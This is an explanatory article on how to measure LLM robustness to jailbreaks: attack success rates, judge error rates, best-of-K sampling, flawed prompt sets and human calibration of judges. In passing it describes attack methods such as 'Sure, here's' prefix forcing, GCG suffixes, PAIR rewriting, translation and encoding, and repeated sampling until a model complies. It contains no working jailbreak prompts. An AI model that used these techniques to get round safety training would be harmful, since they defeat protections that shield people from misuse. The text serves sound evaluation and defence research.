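# Standardised robustness evaluation for language models: checking LLM judges and measuring real failures

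## What a robustness evaluation is and why results are hard to compare

A robustness evaluation measures how often a language model misbehaves when its input is hostile or unusual. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, and academic researchers run them to compare attacks and defences. The result is usually a single percentage.

The word "robustness" has two senses. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, distinguish natural perturbations of the input from adversarial ones. Natural perturbations arise without anyone's intent, as when a user misspells a word, phrases a question oddly, or asks about something unlike the training data. In adversarial perturbations, someone alters the input to make the model fail. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term in this second sense, to mean that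 a model stays safe and keeps to its developer's intentions despite hostile input. Most of the literature on automated judges concerns hostile input, particularly jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the adversarial sense as a worst case:

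$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} d(f(x), f(\tilde{x}))$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the original input, $C(x)$ the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use, and $d$ a measure of how much the output has changed. Nobody can try every input in $C(x)$, so an actual attack gives only a lower bound on $\delta^*$. A successful attack shows a real weakness, but a failed one may mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor.

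For an image classifier, $d$ is trivial because the label either changes or it doesn't. Text has no accepted distance between a refusal and a harmful answer, and many responses fall between the two, so a person or program, called the judge, has to read and assess each response.

### From one request to a percentage

One of the test goals in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is a request for a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving away their passwords. This request is an adequate example for explaining the procedure.

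If the evaluator sends the request as it stands, a safety-trained model will probably refuse. An attack turns the request into a different prompt. It may append an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or encode the request in a format the model can decode, or have a second language model rewrite it again and again in the light of each refusal. The new prompt goes to the target system, meaning the model together with its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), its settings and any filters around it. The target system returns a response. The judge then compares the response with the original goal and outputs 1 for a success and 0 for anything else. The evaluator repeats this for every goal in the set and averages:

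$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J(R_i, G_i)$$

The result is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which the judge marked an attack as successful. Here $N$ is the number of goals, $G_i$ is a goal, $R_i$ is the model's response to the attack for that goal, and $J$ is the judge's verdict.

The judge is meant to apply a success criterion, the written definition of what counts as a success. For example, the criterion determines whether to count a phishing email with a blank in place of the link, or a lecture on how such emails work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses separate notation for the criterion and the judge, because the evaluator wants to know whether outputs meet the criterion but sees only the judge's verdicts, and the judge may apply the criterion badly.

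The formula also doesn't specify how many tries the attacker gets. Most deployed models choose their words partly at random, so a system can refuse the phishing request nine times and comply on the tenth. The one-shot rate is the ASR when the judge sees one response for each goal. The best-of-K rate counts a goal as achieved if the judge marks any of K responses as a success. Publications call both "attack success rate", and some use the term for a third quantity. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines ASR as the share of individual attack prompts that work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both the share of single attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which any attempt did, for an automated attack search called Shade. For cyber misuse, influence operations and general harmful content, single attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search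 could still succeed in most scenarios.

### Judges and their errors

The simplest automated judge is a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". If a response contains none of them, the attack counts as a success. This check takes almost no compute, but it also counts gibberish and harmless answers to harmless questions as successes. A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further on labelled responses so that it outputs little more than a verdict. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that is given the goal, the response and a rubric, and grades the response. Human labellers remain the reference for all of these, but they are too slow and expensive for most experiments, so the field moved from phrase matching and human labels towards language models as judges. Human labellers also don't always agree with each other. The three experts who labelled responses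 for Chao and colleagues agreed about 95% of the time.

Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges on 300 prompts and responses, taking the majority vote of those experts as the truth. The phrase matcher agreed with the experts on 56.0% of them. The best judge, Meta's Llama-3-70B with a custom rubric, agreed on 90.7%. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, but the comparison also exposes a problem unrelated to their age. Agreement rates don't distinguish missed failures from false alarms. Llama Guard, a fine-tuned classifier, agreed with the experts on 72.0% of cases but missed 60.9% of the real failures, so it would make a target system look too safe. The HarmBench classifier agreed on 78.3%, which looks only slightly better, but it missed just 12.7% of the real failures. It also wrongly flagged 26.8% of the harmless responses, so it would tend to make a target system look too dangerous.

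So a judge needs at least two numbers. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Suppose a target system gives 1,000 responses, 100 of them real failures, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, close to what Chao and colleagues measured for GPT-4:

| | Real failures | Harmless responses | Total |
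|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Judge passes | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The evaluator sees 180 flags and reports a failure rate of 18%, when the true rate is 10%. Precision, the share of flagged responses that are real failures, is 90 out of 180, or 50%.

If the developer then improves the system until only 20 of the 1,000 responses are real failures, the same judge flags 18 of those and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Precision falls to about 16% although the judge has not changed, because precision depends on how common failures are. The reported rate falls only from 18% to 11.6%, even though real failures have fallen by a factor of five. An FPR of 10% may also be optimistic under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels, reports that judges' accuracy often drops to near chance on the responses that attacks produce.

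### The image-classifier precedent and the first shared suites

Researchers learned to distrust robustness figures before they turned to language models. In the older literature, an adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers all claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access to the model.

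Seven of the nine defences seemed strong only because of what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. A defence might pass the image through a step that has no usable gradient, or transform it at random before classifying it. The standard attack then failed to find adversarial images, although many still existed. Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing gradient or averaged over the randomness, which broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. They stayed within the threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker knows and may do) that each paper had set for itself. The original figures were calculated correctly, but they measured the success of a weak attack, and readers took them to measure the strength of the defence. Schwinn and colleagues report that later evaluations showed most heuristic defences for classifiers to be flawed, often using attacks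 that already existed when the defence was published.

Language model evaluations have the same problem, and their results also depend on the judge. By early 2024, the literature on automated jailbreaks had grown quickly without a common procedure, and Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine distinct evaluation setups in earlier papers. They also found that the number of tokens (word fragments) the target model may generate, which nobody had standardised, could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% when responses were judged by phrase matching. In response, they built HarmBench, which has 510 harmful behaviours, a fixed response length of 512 tokens and a fine-tuned judge, and used it to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences.

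JailbreakBench followed within months. It was smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours, but Chao and colleagues paired each one with a harmless request on the same topic, so that a model could not look robust by refusing everything. They also published the attack prompts and the responses, which many earlier papers had withheld. StrongREJECT, from the same year, focused on grading and scored responses on a scale instead of as successes or failures.

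HarmBench and JailbreakBench each supplied a benchmark and a protocol, which people often conflate. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts. A protocol includes every choice that determines the result: the prompts, the attack and its budget, the target system's settings, the judge and its rubric, and the rule for combining verdicts into one rate. Later papers often use a benchmark without its protocol, so results reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations that used only 40, 50 or 100 prompts from an existing set, often with little explanation of how they were chosen. They also describe judging practice as fragmented, with some papers not specifying their method.

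### When one paper reports 95% and another 3%

JailbreakBench's results contain a gap nearly this wide. Against Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, Chao and colleagues measured an ASR of 0% for PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request, and 3% for GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters. A third attack, which combines a hand-written template with random search, reached 90%. The goals, target model and judge were the same throughout. The 3% measures only how well GCG, as run, worked against this model, and anyone who quoted it as the model's robustness would repeat the mistake of 2018. Readers need to know which attack produced each figure and whether anybody tried a stronger one.

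Results also depend on the evaluation suite. Mazeika and colleagues measured 31.8% for GCG against the same Llama 2 model, roughly ten times the JailbreakBench figure. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since JailbreakBench's 3 successes in 100 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower values mainly to harder goals and a more conservative judge. That seems likely, but the suites also differ in response length (150 tokens against 512), and the two headline figures are not enough to work out how much each difference contributes. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such differences are often impossible to correct for afterwards unless the experimenters kept very detailed logs.

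Settings that a paper might not mention can matter as much. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B, a later model in the same family, and varied only details such as the chat template, the filtering of unusual characters and the numerical precision of the model's weights. A careful researcher might have chosen any of these variants. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system message.

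Results also depend on how successes are counted. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison from 2023 in which a new attack scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31 on the same model. GCG's score was a one-shot success rate, but for the new attack, the attackers had generated 392 responses to each prompt and kept the one that looked most harmful. With that many tries, a prompt that works only 1% of the time succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the new attack's one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all of the sampling settings that supposedly made the model vulnerable, so most of its advantage had come from keeping the best of many responses.

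They propose two conditions for a meaningful comparison. First, the two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, which 0.89 and 0.31 did not. Second, each rate must validly measure its quantity, which requires prompts that are actually harmful and a judge whose verdicts follow the success criterion.

The 95% and the 3% can fail both conditions at once. Suppose a target system never misbehaves, and a judge wrongly flags 3% of its harmless responses, independently each time. A team that scores one response per goal will report 3%. A second team that uses the same system and judge, but counts a goal as a failure if any of 99 responses is flagged, will report $1 - 0.97^{99}$, or 95%. To tell this case from a real difference in safety, a reader needs to know the number of responses behind each verdict and the judge's false positive rate on the tested system's responses.

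## Fixing what is tested: success criterion, prompts, attack effort and settings

The number of responses behind each verdict is one of several things an evaluator has to settle before sending the first prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues collect these decisions in what they call a probabilistic threat model. Unlike an ordinary threat model, it treats the attacker's goals as draws from a population, much as a pollster treats voters. It has three parts:

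$$\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$$

Here $s$ is the success criterion, which gives 1 for misbehaviour and 0 for anything else. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of goals, the population of harmful requests the evaluator wants to know about. $\mathcal{C}$ stands for the conditions, such as what the attacker can see, how much effort they may use, and whether they develop the attack on the target system or on another model.

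An experimenter has none of these directly. The judge stands in for $s$, a list of prompts stands in for $\mathcal{D}$, and some particular code, budget and settings stand in for $\mathcal{C}$. The experimenter also needs a rule for combining the verdicts on single responses into one verdict per goal. Once all of this is fixed, there is a definite unknown quantity for the ASR to estimate. For a one-shot rate it is the probability that a single response $R$ to a randomly drawn goal $G$ meets the criterion:

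$$\Pr_{G \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[s(R, G) = 1\right]$$

For a best-of-K rate it is the probability that at least one of $K$ responses does:

$$\Pr_{G \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{k \le K} s(R_k, G) = 1\right]$$

Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on the old one. These figures can't show which treatment is better. They call the need for comparable quantities *conceptual coherence* and the need for accurate rates *measurement validity*. Confidence intervals don't account for failures of either kind, because they only deal with chance, and these errors don't shrink as the sample grows.

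Identical procedures are neither sufficient nor always necessary for a fair comparison. For example, comparing toxic speech in English and French requires one definition of toxic speech but a different set of prompts for each language. The framework matters only to people who want to measure a rate. A red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) can report a single jailbreak as proof that a weakness exists, without defining a distribution of goals.

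### Writing down what counts as a success

Many published evaluations choose a judge without first defining success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the results can depend on what counts as success. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests per model, and scored the results in several ways. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data and translated the answers back into English. Phrase matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), which ranked this attack first of the eight. A prompted judge using the StrongREJECT rubric, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is, counted only 4 (2.7%) and ranked it last.

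Nguyen and colleagues read a selection of 50 responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response isn't a refusal, but it is useless to someone with bad intentions. It counts as a success if the criterion is "the model did not refuse", but not if the criterion is "the model gave useful harmful help". An evaluator has to choose between these before asking how accurate the judge is. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) also links inconsistent definitions of harmfulness to results that nobody can compare.

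A precise criterion can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining misbehaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this definition with perfect accuracy, but the resulting ASR would have nothing to do with safety. They call this a conceptual gap, as opposed to a measurement error. In practice the gaps are subtler. Most jailbreak papers equate safety with refusal, so it is unclear how to score a response that declines the dangerous part of a request and helps with the rest.

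For the phishing request, the criterion would also have to specify whether a message too clumsy to fool anybody counts. If the judge outputs a score, the cut-off is part of the criterion too. Nguyen and colleagues used 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a different cut-off would have produced different rates from the same responses. People also disagree about which content is harmful, and careful drafting cannot resolve that disagreement.

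### Whether the prompts test the policy

A prompt belongs in the test only if a system that fully complied with it would meet the success criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this for a published set of 160 prompts and found serious problems. Chu and colleagues wrote the set in 2024 for a large comparison of jailbreaks, with ten prompts for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of major AI providers.

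The first warning sign was a high ASR without any attack. When Chu and colleagues sent the prompts unmodified, it ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B to 52% for Vicuna 7B, another small open model from 2023. In some categories, including adult content, it reached 80% to 94%. Either these models were complying with very harmful requests most of the time, or many of the requests were harmless. The adult content category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. A helpful answer to either seems unlikely to break any provider's policy.

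Chouldechova and colleagues then checked each of the ten prompts on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. The policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They found that complying would clearly violate the policy for only 1 prompt, would be borderline for 7, and would clearly not violate it for 2.

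The phrasing caused most of the trouble. Many of the prompts begin with "Can you" and name no candidate, voters or issue, so they read as questions about what the model can do. Llama 3 responded to one of the two harmless prompts, a request for help producing social media posts for a campaign, by asking for more information. It refused the one clear violation, a question about how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure to enforce an explicit prohibition.

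The audit is one team's reading, and a stricter reader might count all seven borderline prompts as violations, but the category would still be flawed. A system that follows the policy perfectly has a true violation rate of zero. If the judge marks every helpful answer as a success, that system gets an ASR of 20% on the strict reading, where it answers 2 of the 10 prompts, and 90% on the lenient reading, where it answers 9.

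Comparisons between categories are also problematic because nobody has matched the categories for difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. An ASR of 60% for adult content and 20% for hate speech may only mean that the hate speech prompts were more blatant. The comparison would be meaningful if the prompts in both categories came from real users' requests, because the rates would then describe how often the system fails in practice.

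Other flaws push the ASR down. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets, greatly overuse alarming expressions such as "commit identity theft", which even unskilled criminals would rarely type. A model can learn to refuse such wording without learning to recognise harmful intent in more careful requests, so it would look safer in testing than it is in use. Beyer and colleagues add that most prompts in the common sets are short, in English and limited to a single turn, and that some sets are highly repetitive. One contains 20 prompts that ask how to use cultural studies for harm. An evaluator learns much less from these near-copies than from 20 distinct requests, but each still counts separately in the denominator.

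The sets also leave out some requests. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) points out that institutions in the Global North create most of these datasets, with little input from elsewhere or from marginalised groups, so harms specific to those groups may go untested. Because some of these flaws raise the ASR and others lower it, an evaluator can't correct for them with a rule of thumb and has to read the prompts, which takes perhaps a day for a set of 160.

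### How many prompts, and which ones

Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. The interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, and the standard error of a proportion, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is about 4 percentage points here. Halving the interval takes four times as many prompts because the standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$, the number of prompts. Most of the public sets they list contain between 100 and 500 harmful prompts, and papers often use only part of a set.

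This is too few prompts for many of the comparisons people want to make. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 50% and 55%, an evaluator would need around 1,560 prompts for each system, by the standard calculation for independent samples. The interval also accounts only for random variation from sampling the prompts from a larger population. Randomness in the target system's responses, errors by the judge and a mismatch between the prompts and real requests all add to the uncertainty.

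Beyer and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a 2024 claim by Guan and colleagues that OpenAI's o1 was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts from a published chart. On the 313 harmful prompts of StrongREJECT, o1 behaved correctly 274 times and Claude 247 times, a difference that chance would rarely produce ($p \approx 0.004$). On the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest, a set for measuring over-refusal, the counts were 232 and 222, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p \approx 0.12$). The claim is true only if both differences are real, so the public data alone don't support it. Beyer and colleagues still consider the overall finding sound because Guan and colleagues also had larger internal datasets, but readers outside OpenAI can't check those.

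Both models answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt might have been a more sensitive test. That requires the verdict for each prompt, which a chart of totals doesn't show.

Larger prompt sets take more compute. With its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes through the target model for every prompt. PAIR can need 60 responses each from the target, the attacker's model and the judge. Researchers with limited budgets therefore use a subset. If they choose it by hand or don't document the choice, the interval above no longer applies because the prompts aren't a random sample. Other researchers also have to rerun every earlier attack on the new subset to make a comparison.

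Beyer and colleagues propose that each new dataset include a small fixed subset for development, with the full set used for headline results. They acknowledge that reviewers may start accepting results on the subset as sufficient. They also present the case for small datasets, which is strong when the effect is large.

If an attack succeeds on all 50 prompts, the 95% interval for the true success rate starts at about 93%, which is enough to conclude that the target system is weak. But 50 prompts are far too few to rank two defences that differ by only a few percentage points.

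If a developer adds a benchmark's prompts to the training data between two releases, the second release may score better without being any safer on new requests. Training a model to resist one attack can also leave it vulnerable to attacks that work differently. GCG searches for text that makes the model begin its answer with a set phrase, usually "Sure, here". Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 to withstand GCG, and Beyer and colleagues report that it also held up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same phrases. It remained vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on them. Beyer and colleagues recommend using separate prompts for training and evaluation, and adding new held-out prompts regularly, for instance every quarter.

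### Settings of the target system and the attack code

Beyer and colleagues found the spread for GCG against Llama-3.1-8B by testing six configurations, all on the first 100 HarmBench prompts. The chat template is the formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and the filter removes attack strings that a user could not send.

| Chat template | Filter on attack strings | Precision of weights | ASR |
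|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's recommended template | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Hugging Face default | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's recommended template | From public GCG code | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's recommended template | Non-ASCII characters allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's recommended template | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

The search is partly random and the table has one figure per configuration, so chance may explain some of the differences among the first five rows, but it can't plausibly explain the drop to 47%. From that lower figure, an evaluator who forgot the system message would have concluded that the model was much more robust.

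A single invisible character can have a similar effect. Llama 2 begins each response with a whitespace token, which disappears when software converts the tokens into text. If the attack code ignores this token, GCG wastes effort trying to suppress it. Beyer and colleagues measured an ASR of 63% after 250 steps with the faulty code and 91% with the corrected code. This is another case of the obfuscated-gradient problem, caused accidentally by the attacker.

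Errors in the filter tend to inflate the ASR instead. Some widely used code lets the search include control tokens, or token sequences that no typed text could produce. The attack then works in testing but not when entered in a chat window. Beyer and colleagues advise developers to store every attack as a plain string that a user could paste into the chat.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

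$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success rises from 1% with one attempt to 10% with ten, 63% with 100 and 98% with 392, even though the attack itself is no stronger.

The score of 0.89 that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined was based on 392 responses per goal. Huang and colleagues had kept the prompts unchanged and generated eight responses at each of 49 decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. For GCG, which scored 0.31, they ran 500 optimisation steps and tested only the final string. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a closer match would have been to test 392 of the 500 strings GCG produced and count a goal as achieved if any of them worked.

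Their own experiment also explains why random settings seemed so dangerous. As the temperature (the amount of randomness) rose, the average one-shot rate hardly moved, but the successes spread over more prompts. Suppose that, of ten prompts, two always succeed at a low temperature and eight never do. The one-shot and best-of-49 rates are then both 20%. If each prompt instead succeeds 20% of the time at a high temperature, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%.

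So nobody can calculate a best-of-K rate from an average one-shot rate. Putting the average into the formula above gives the right answer only if all goals are equally difficult, and otherwise gives one that is too high. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by assuming that success probabilities vary between goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals that are still unbroken then shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. If an evaluator has measured the rate at $n$ attempts, the estimate for a larger number $N$ is

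$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

where $a$ comes from fitting the distribution to the observed successes. It is small when many goals have a success probability near zero. With $a = 0.4$ and 26% of goals unbroken after 100 attempts, about 10% would remain after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict the attack success rate at 1,000. They report an average error of 1.66 percentage points in their abstract and 1.25 in their introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The method needs only a tenth of the queries, but it assumes independent attempts, which rules out attacks that learn from each refusal. The fitted value also applies only to one combination of attack, target system, judge and prompts.

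### The repeated-sampling baseline

If many attempts are enough to raise the ASR, a new attack should have to outperform repeated use of the unmodified prompt. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, each with about 50 attempts per goal, to a baseline of one attempt with the unmodified prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too, and its ASR on Llama 2 7B rose to 0.83 at a temperature of 2.0. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others below 0.6.

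This result has weaknesses. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, 2.0 is an unusually high temperature, and many of the prompts were the doubtful ones from the audit. Nguyen and colleagues ran a more ordinary version, with 50 requests from AdvBench and a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. With one response per request, Llama 2 7B had an ASR of 0% under all three of their judges. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% under phrase matching, 80% under a fine-tuned classifier and 50% under the prompted judge. They also read the responses informally themselves and put the ASR at about 42%.

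The effect of repetition therefore seems real, but an overly lenient judge can double its measured size. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. Both experiments used Llama 2, so neither is evidence about current systems.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for somewhat later models. It tested 11 attacks on five models, allowing up to 100 queries per goal. One attack repeatedly made random changes to the prompt, with no second model to guide it. It succeeded 96.0% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 54.5% on GPT-4o, and averaged 81.3% across the five models. Six of the seven attacks that used a language model to search for prompts had lower averages. These models are no longer current either, and a single automated judge determined the success rates, but the results support Nguyen and colleagues' advice to run unmodified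 requests with the same number of attempts and the same settings as the attack.

### Comparing attacks at the same budget

The ranking of attacks can depend on the query budget. On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues compared the random-change attack with one that uses a second model to explore a tree of rewordings. The tree search led 60.5% to 43.5% after five queries, but the random changes led 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini after only 15 attempts.

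Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna. An iterative rewording attack beat a fictional-scenario template by 64% to 32% when the rewording attack could use up to 25 responses and the template only one. When both could use up to five, the template won by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of the difference.

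He et al. recommend reporting the ASR at every budget up to a limit, which gives a curve instead of a single point. With a single rate, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes, a goal counts the same whether it took one query or the entire budget. In conversations, the budget has to include the number of turns and restarts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) reports that some multi-turn attacks depend heavily on how much searching the evaluator allows, while others are fairly stable.

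There is less agreement on the unit for measuring attack effort. He and colleagues count queries to the target system, because every attack without access to the model's internals has to make them, anyone can count them, and providers limit them or suspend accounts that send too many suspicious ones. Other researchers count computing operations. This count includes the work of the attacker's own models, but outsiders can only estimate it for a closed system. The two measures can differ widely. The attack that needed the fewest queries in He and colleagues' comparison, 3.9 on average, made heavy use of a second model to prepare them. Queries seem the better unit for a hosted product. For a model that anyone can download, no provider limits queries, so computing time or money is closer to what limits an attacker.

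Evaluators also need to say what "best" refers to. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which any prompt template succeeds, and others use it for the success rate of the single best template across all goals. If one template works on half of the goals and another works on the other half, the first rate is 100% and the second is 50%. Choosing the best template on the same goals used for the final score inflates the result further, which is another reason to keep development prompts separate.

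### Choices to fix before the first run

Papers often inherit two other settings from earlier code. The first is the decoding method, which is usually greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token. This makes results easier to repeat, but most chat products work differently, and greedy decoding can miss cases where a model complies only occasionally. Nguyen and colleagues propose keeping greedy decoding as a control and also testing at the settings users get.

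Beyer and colleagues favour judging the full response, up to where the model ends its turn, because a user would see all of it. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the ASR falls as responses get longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge is at fault, because extra text at the end of a harmful answer shouldn't normally make it harmless. Alternatively, the model may start with "Sure, here's" and then change course, so that a short extract looks like compliance but the full response doesn't. A fixed cut-off can't show which explanation is right.

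For a company that wants to test a chat product for fraud, a protocol might look like this. The numbers are only an illustration.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | A usable fraudulent message counts, even with a blank for the link; a general explanation of fraud does not |
| Data split | 100 requests for development and 500 for the reported result, none of them used in safety training |
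| System prompt and filters | Those of the released product, with the version and date |
| Decoding | The product's default settings |
| Response length | Up to the end of the model's turn |
| K | 1 and 100, with the curve in between |
| Attack budget | 100 queries per goal, with calls to the attacker's own models counted separately |
| Baseline | Unmodified requests with the same K and settings |

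The company would also have to decide when to stop attacking a goal. He and colleagues stop at the first success, which saves queries and still yields the full curve up to the limit. But this leaves at most one success per goal, which is little evidence for estimating how likely each goal is to succeed. If the company wants to extrapolate to larger budgets or apply a different judge later, it should collect and keep all 100 responses for every goal.

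## Checking the judge against human labels

A company that follows this protocol for its chat product stores 50,000 responses, 100 for each of 500 requests. Reading them at a minute each would take one person more than 800 hours, so the judge grades all of them and people read and label a sample, called the calibration set. The company uses the human labels to measure the judge's TPR and FPR on these responses, and to estimate the failure rate without relying on the judge's accuracy.

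### The labelling guide

A success criterion is often only a sentence or two, and labellers soon find real responses it doesn't cover. In the fraud example, a usable message counts as a success even with a blank for the link. Labellers will also see messages that stop halfway, messages that end by urging the user not to send them, and refusals followed by a complete message. The labelling guide adds a ruling and an example for each of these cases.

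The easiest way to find such cases is for two people to label perhaps 30 development responses separately and compare their labels. They then rewrite the guide wherever they differed, and those responses stay out of the calibration set.

The evaluator should write the labelling guide from the success criterion, not from the judge's rubric. If the guide repeats a fault in the rubric, the labellers and the judge will make the same mistake, and comparing their labels can't reveal it.

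Improving the judge's prompt requires separate labels too. Chrome for Developers' guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends refining the prompt until the judge's verdicts consistently match human ones, then testing the judge on new inputs. A prompt tuned on 200 responses will partly fit the quirks of those responses, so agreement on them will be higher than on new ones.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged responses

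Suppose the judge has flagged 200 of 1,000 responses. The evaluator draws 100 at random from the flagged responses and 100 at random from the other 800. Labellers find 80 real failures in the flagged sample and 3 in the unflagged sample. Each labelled response represents two flagged responses or eight unflagged ones:

| | Responses | Labelled | Real failures found | Estimated real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
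| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 80 | 160 |
| Unflagged | 800 | 100 | 3 | 24 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 83 | 184 |

The estimated failure rate is 18.4%. The judge flagged 160 of an estimated 184 real failures, so its TPR is 87%. It also flagged 40 of an estimated 816 harmless responses, which gives an FPR of 4.9%. In general, if the judge flags a share $w$ of all responses, and the share of real failures is $a$ among the labelled flagged responses and $b$ among the labelled unflagged ones, then

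$$\hat{\pi} = wa + (1-w)b, \qquad \text{TPR} = \frac{wa}{\hat{\pi}}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{w(1-a)}{1-\hat{\pi}}$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the estimated failure rate.

Labelling only the flagged responses would cover most of the failures but leave out those the judge missed. In this example, it would show a precision of 80% and suggest a failure rate of 16%, without revealing the 24 missed failures. It would also favour judges that flag few responses. A judge that flagged only the ten most blatant responses could have perfect precision while missing nearly all the failures.

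Another mistake is to pool the 200 labels without weighting them. This would give a failure rate of 83 in 200, or 41.5%, a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 17%. All three are wrong because flagged responses make up half of the sample but only a fifth of all responses.

A simple random sample of 200 would avoid the weighting, but it would contain only about 37 real failures. The evaluator would need roughly 600 random labels to estimate the failure rate as precisely as with 200 labels split evenly between the two groups.

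Even so, 200 labels leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for the failure rate runs from roughly 15% to 22%. The TPR is less certain because it depends on just three missed failures. Finding 3 in 100 is compatible with a true share between about 0.6% and 8.5%, or 5 to 68 missed failures among the 800 unflagged responses. The TPR could then be anywhere from 70% to 97%, so any extra labelling should go mostly to unflagged responses. If the unflagged sample had contained no failures, the true share could still be as high as about 3%, or 24 missed failures.

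If a judge catches 18 of 20 known failures, its measured true positive rate (TPR) is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 68% to 99%, so the judge might miss almost none of the failures or almost a third of them. An evaluator would need around 140 real failures to narrow the interval to about 5 percentage points either way. If one response in ten is a failure, a simple random sample would need about 1,400 responses to supply that many. Published checks of judges are sometimes much smaller than this.

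### Labelling blind and resolving disagreements

The labellers should see the original request and the full response, but not the judge's verdict. People who know the verdict may agree with it in doubtful cases, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is. The evaluator should also shuffle flagged and unflagged responses together and, where possible, hide which target system and attack produced them.

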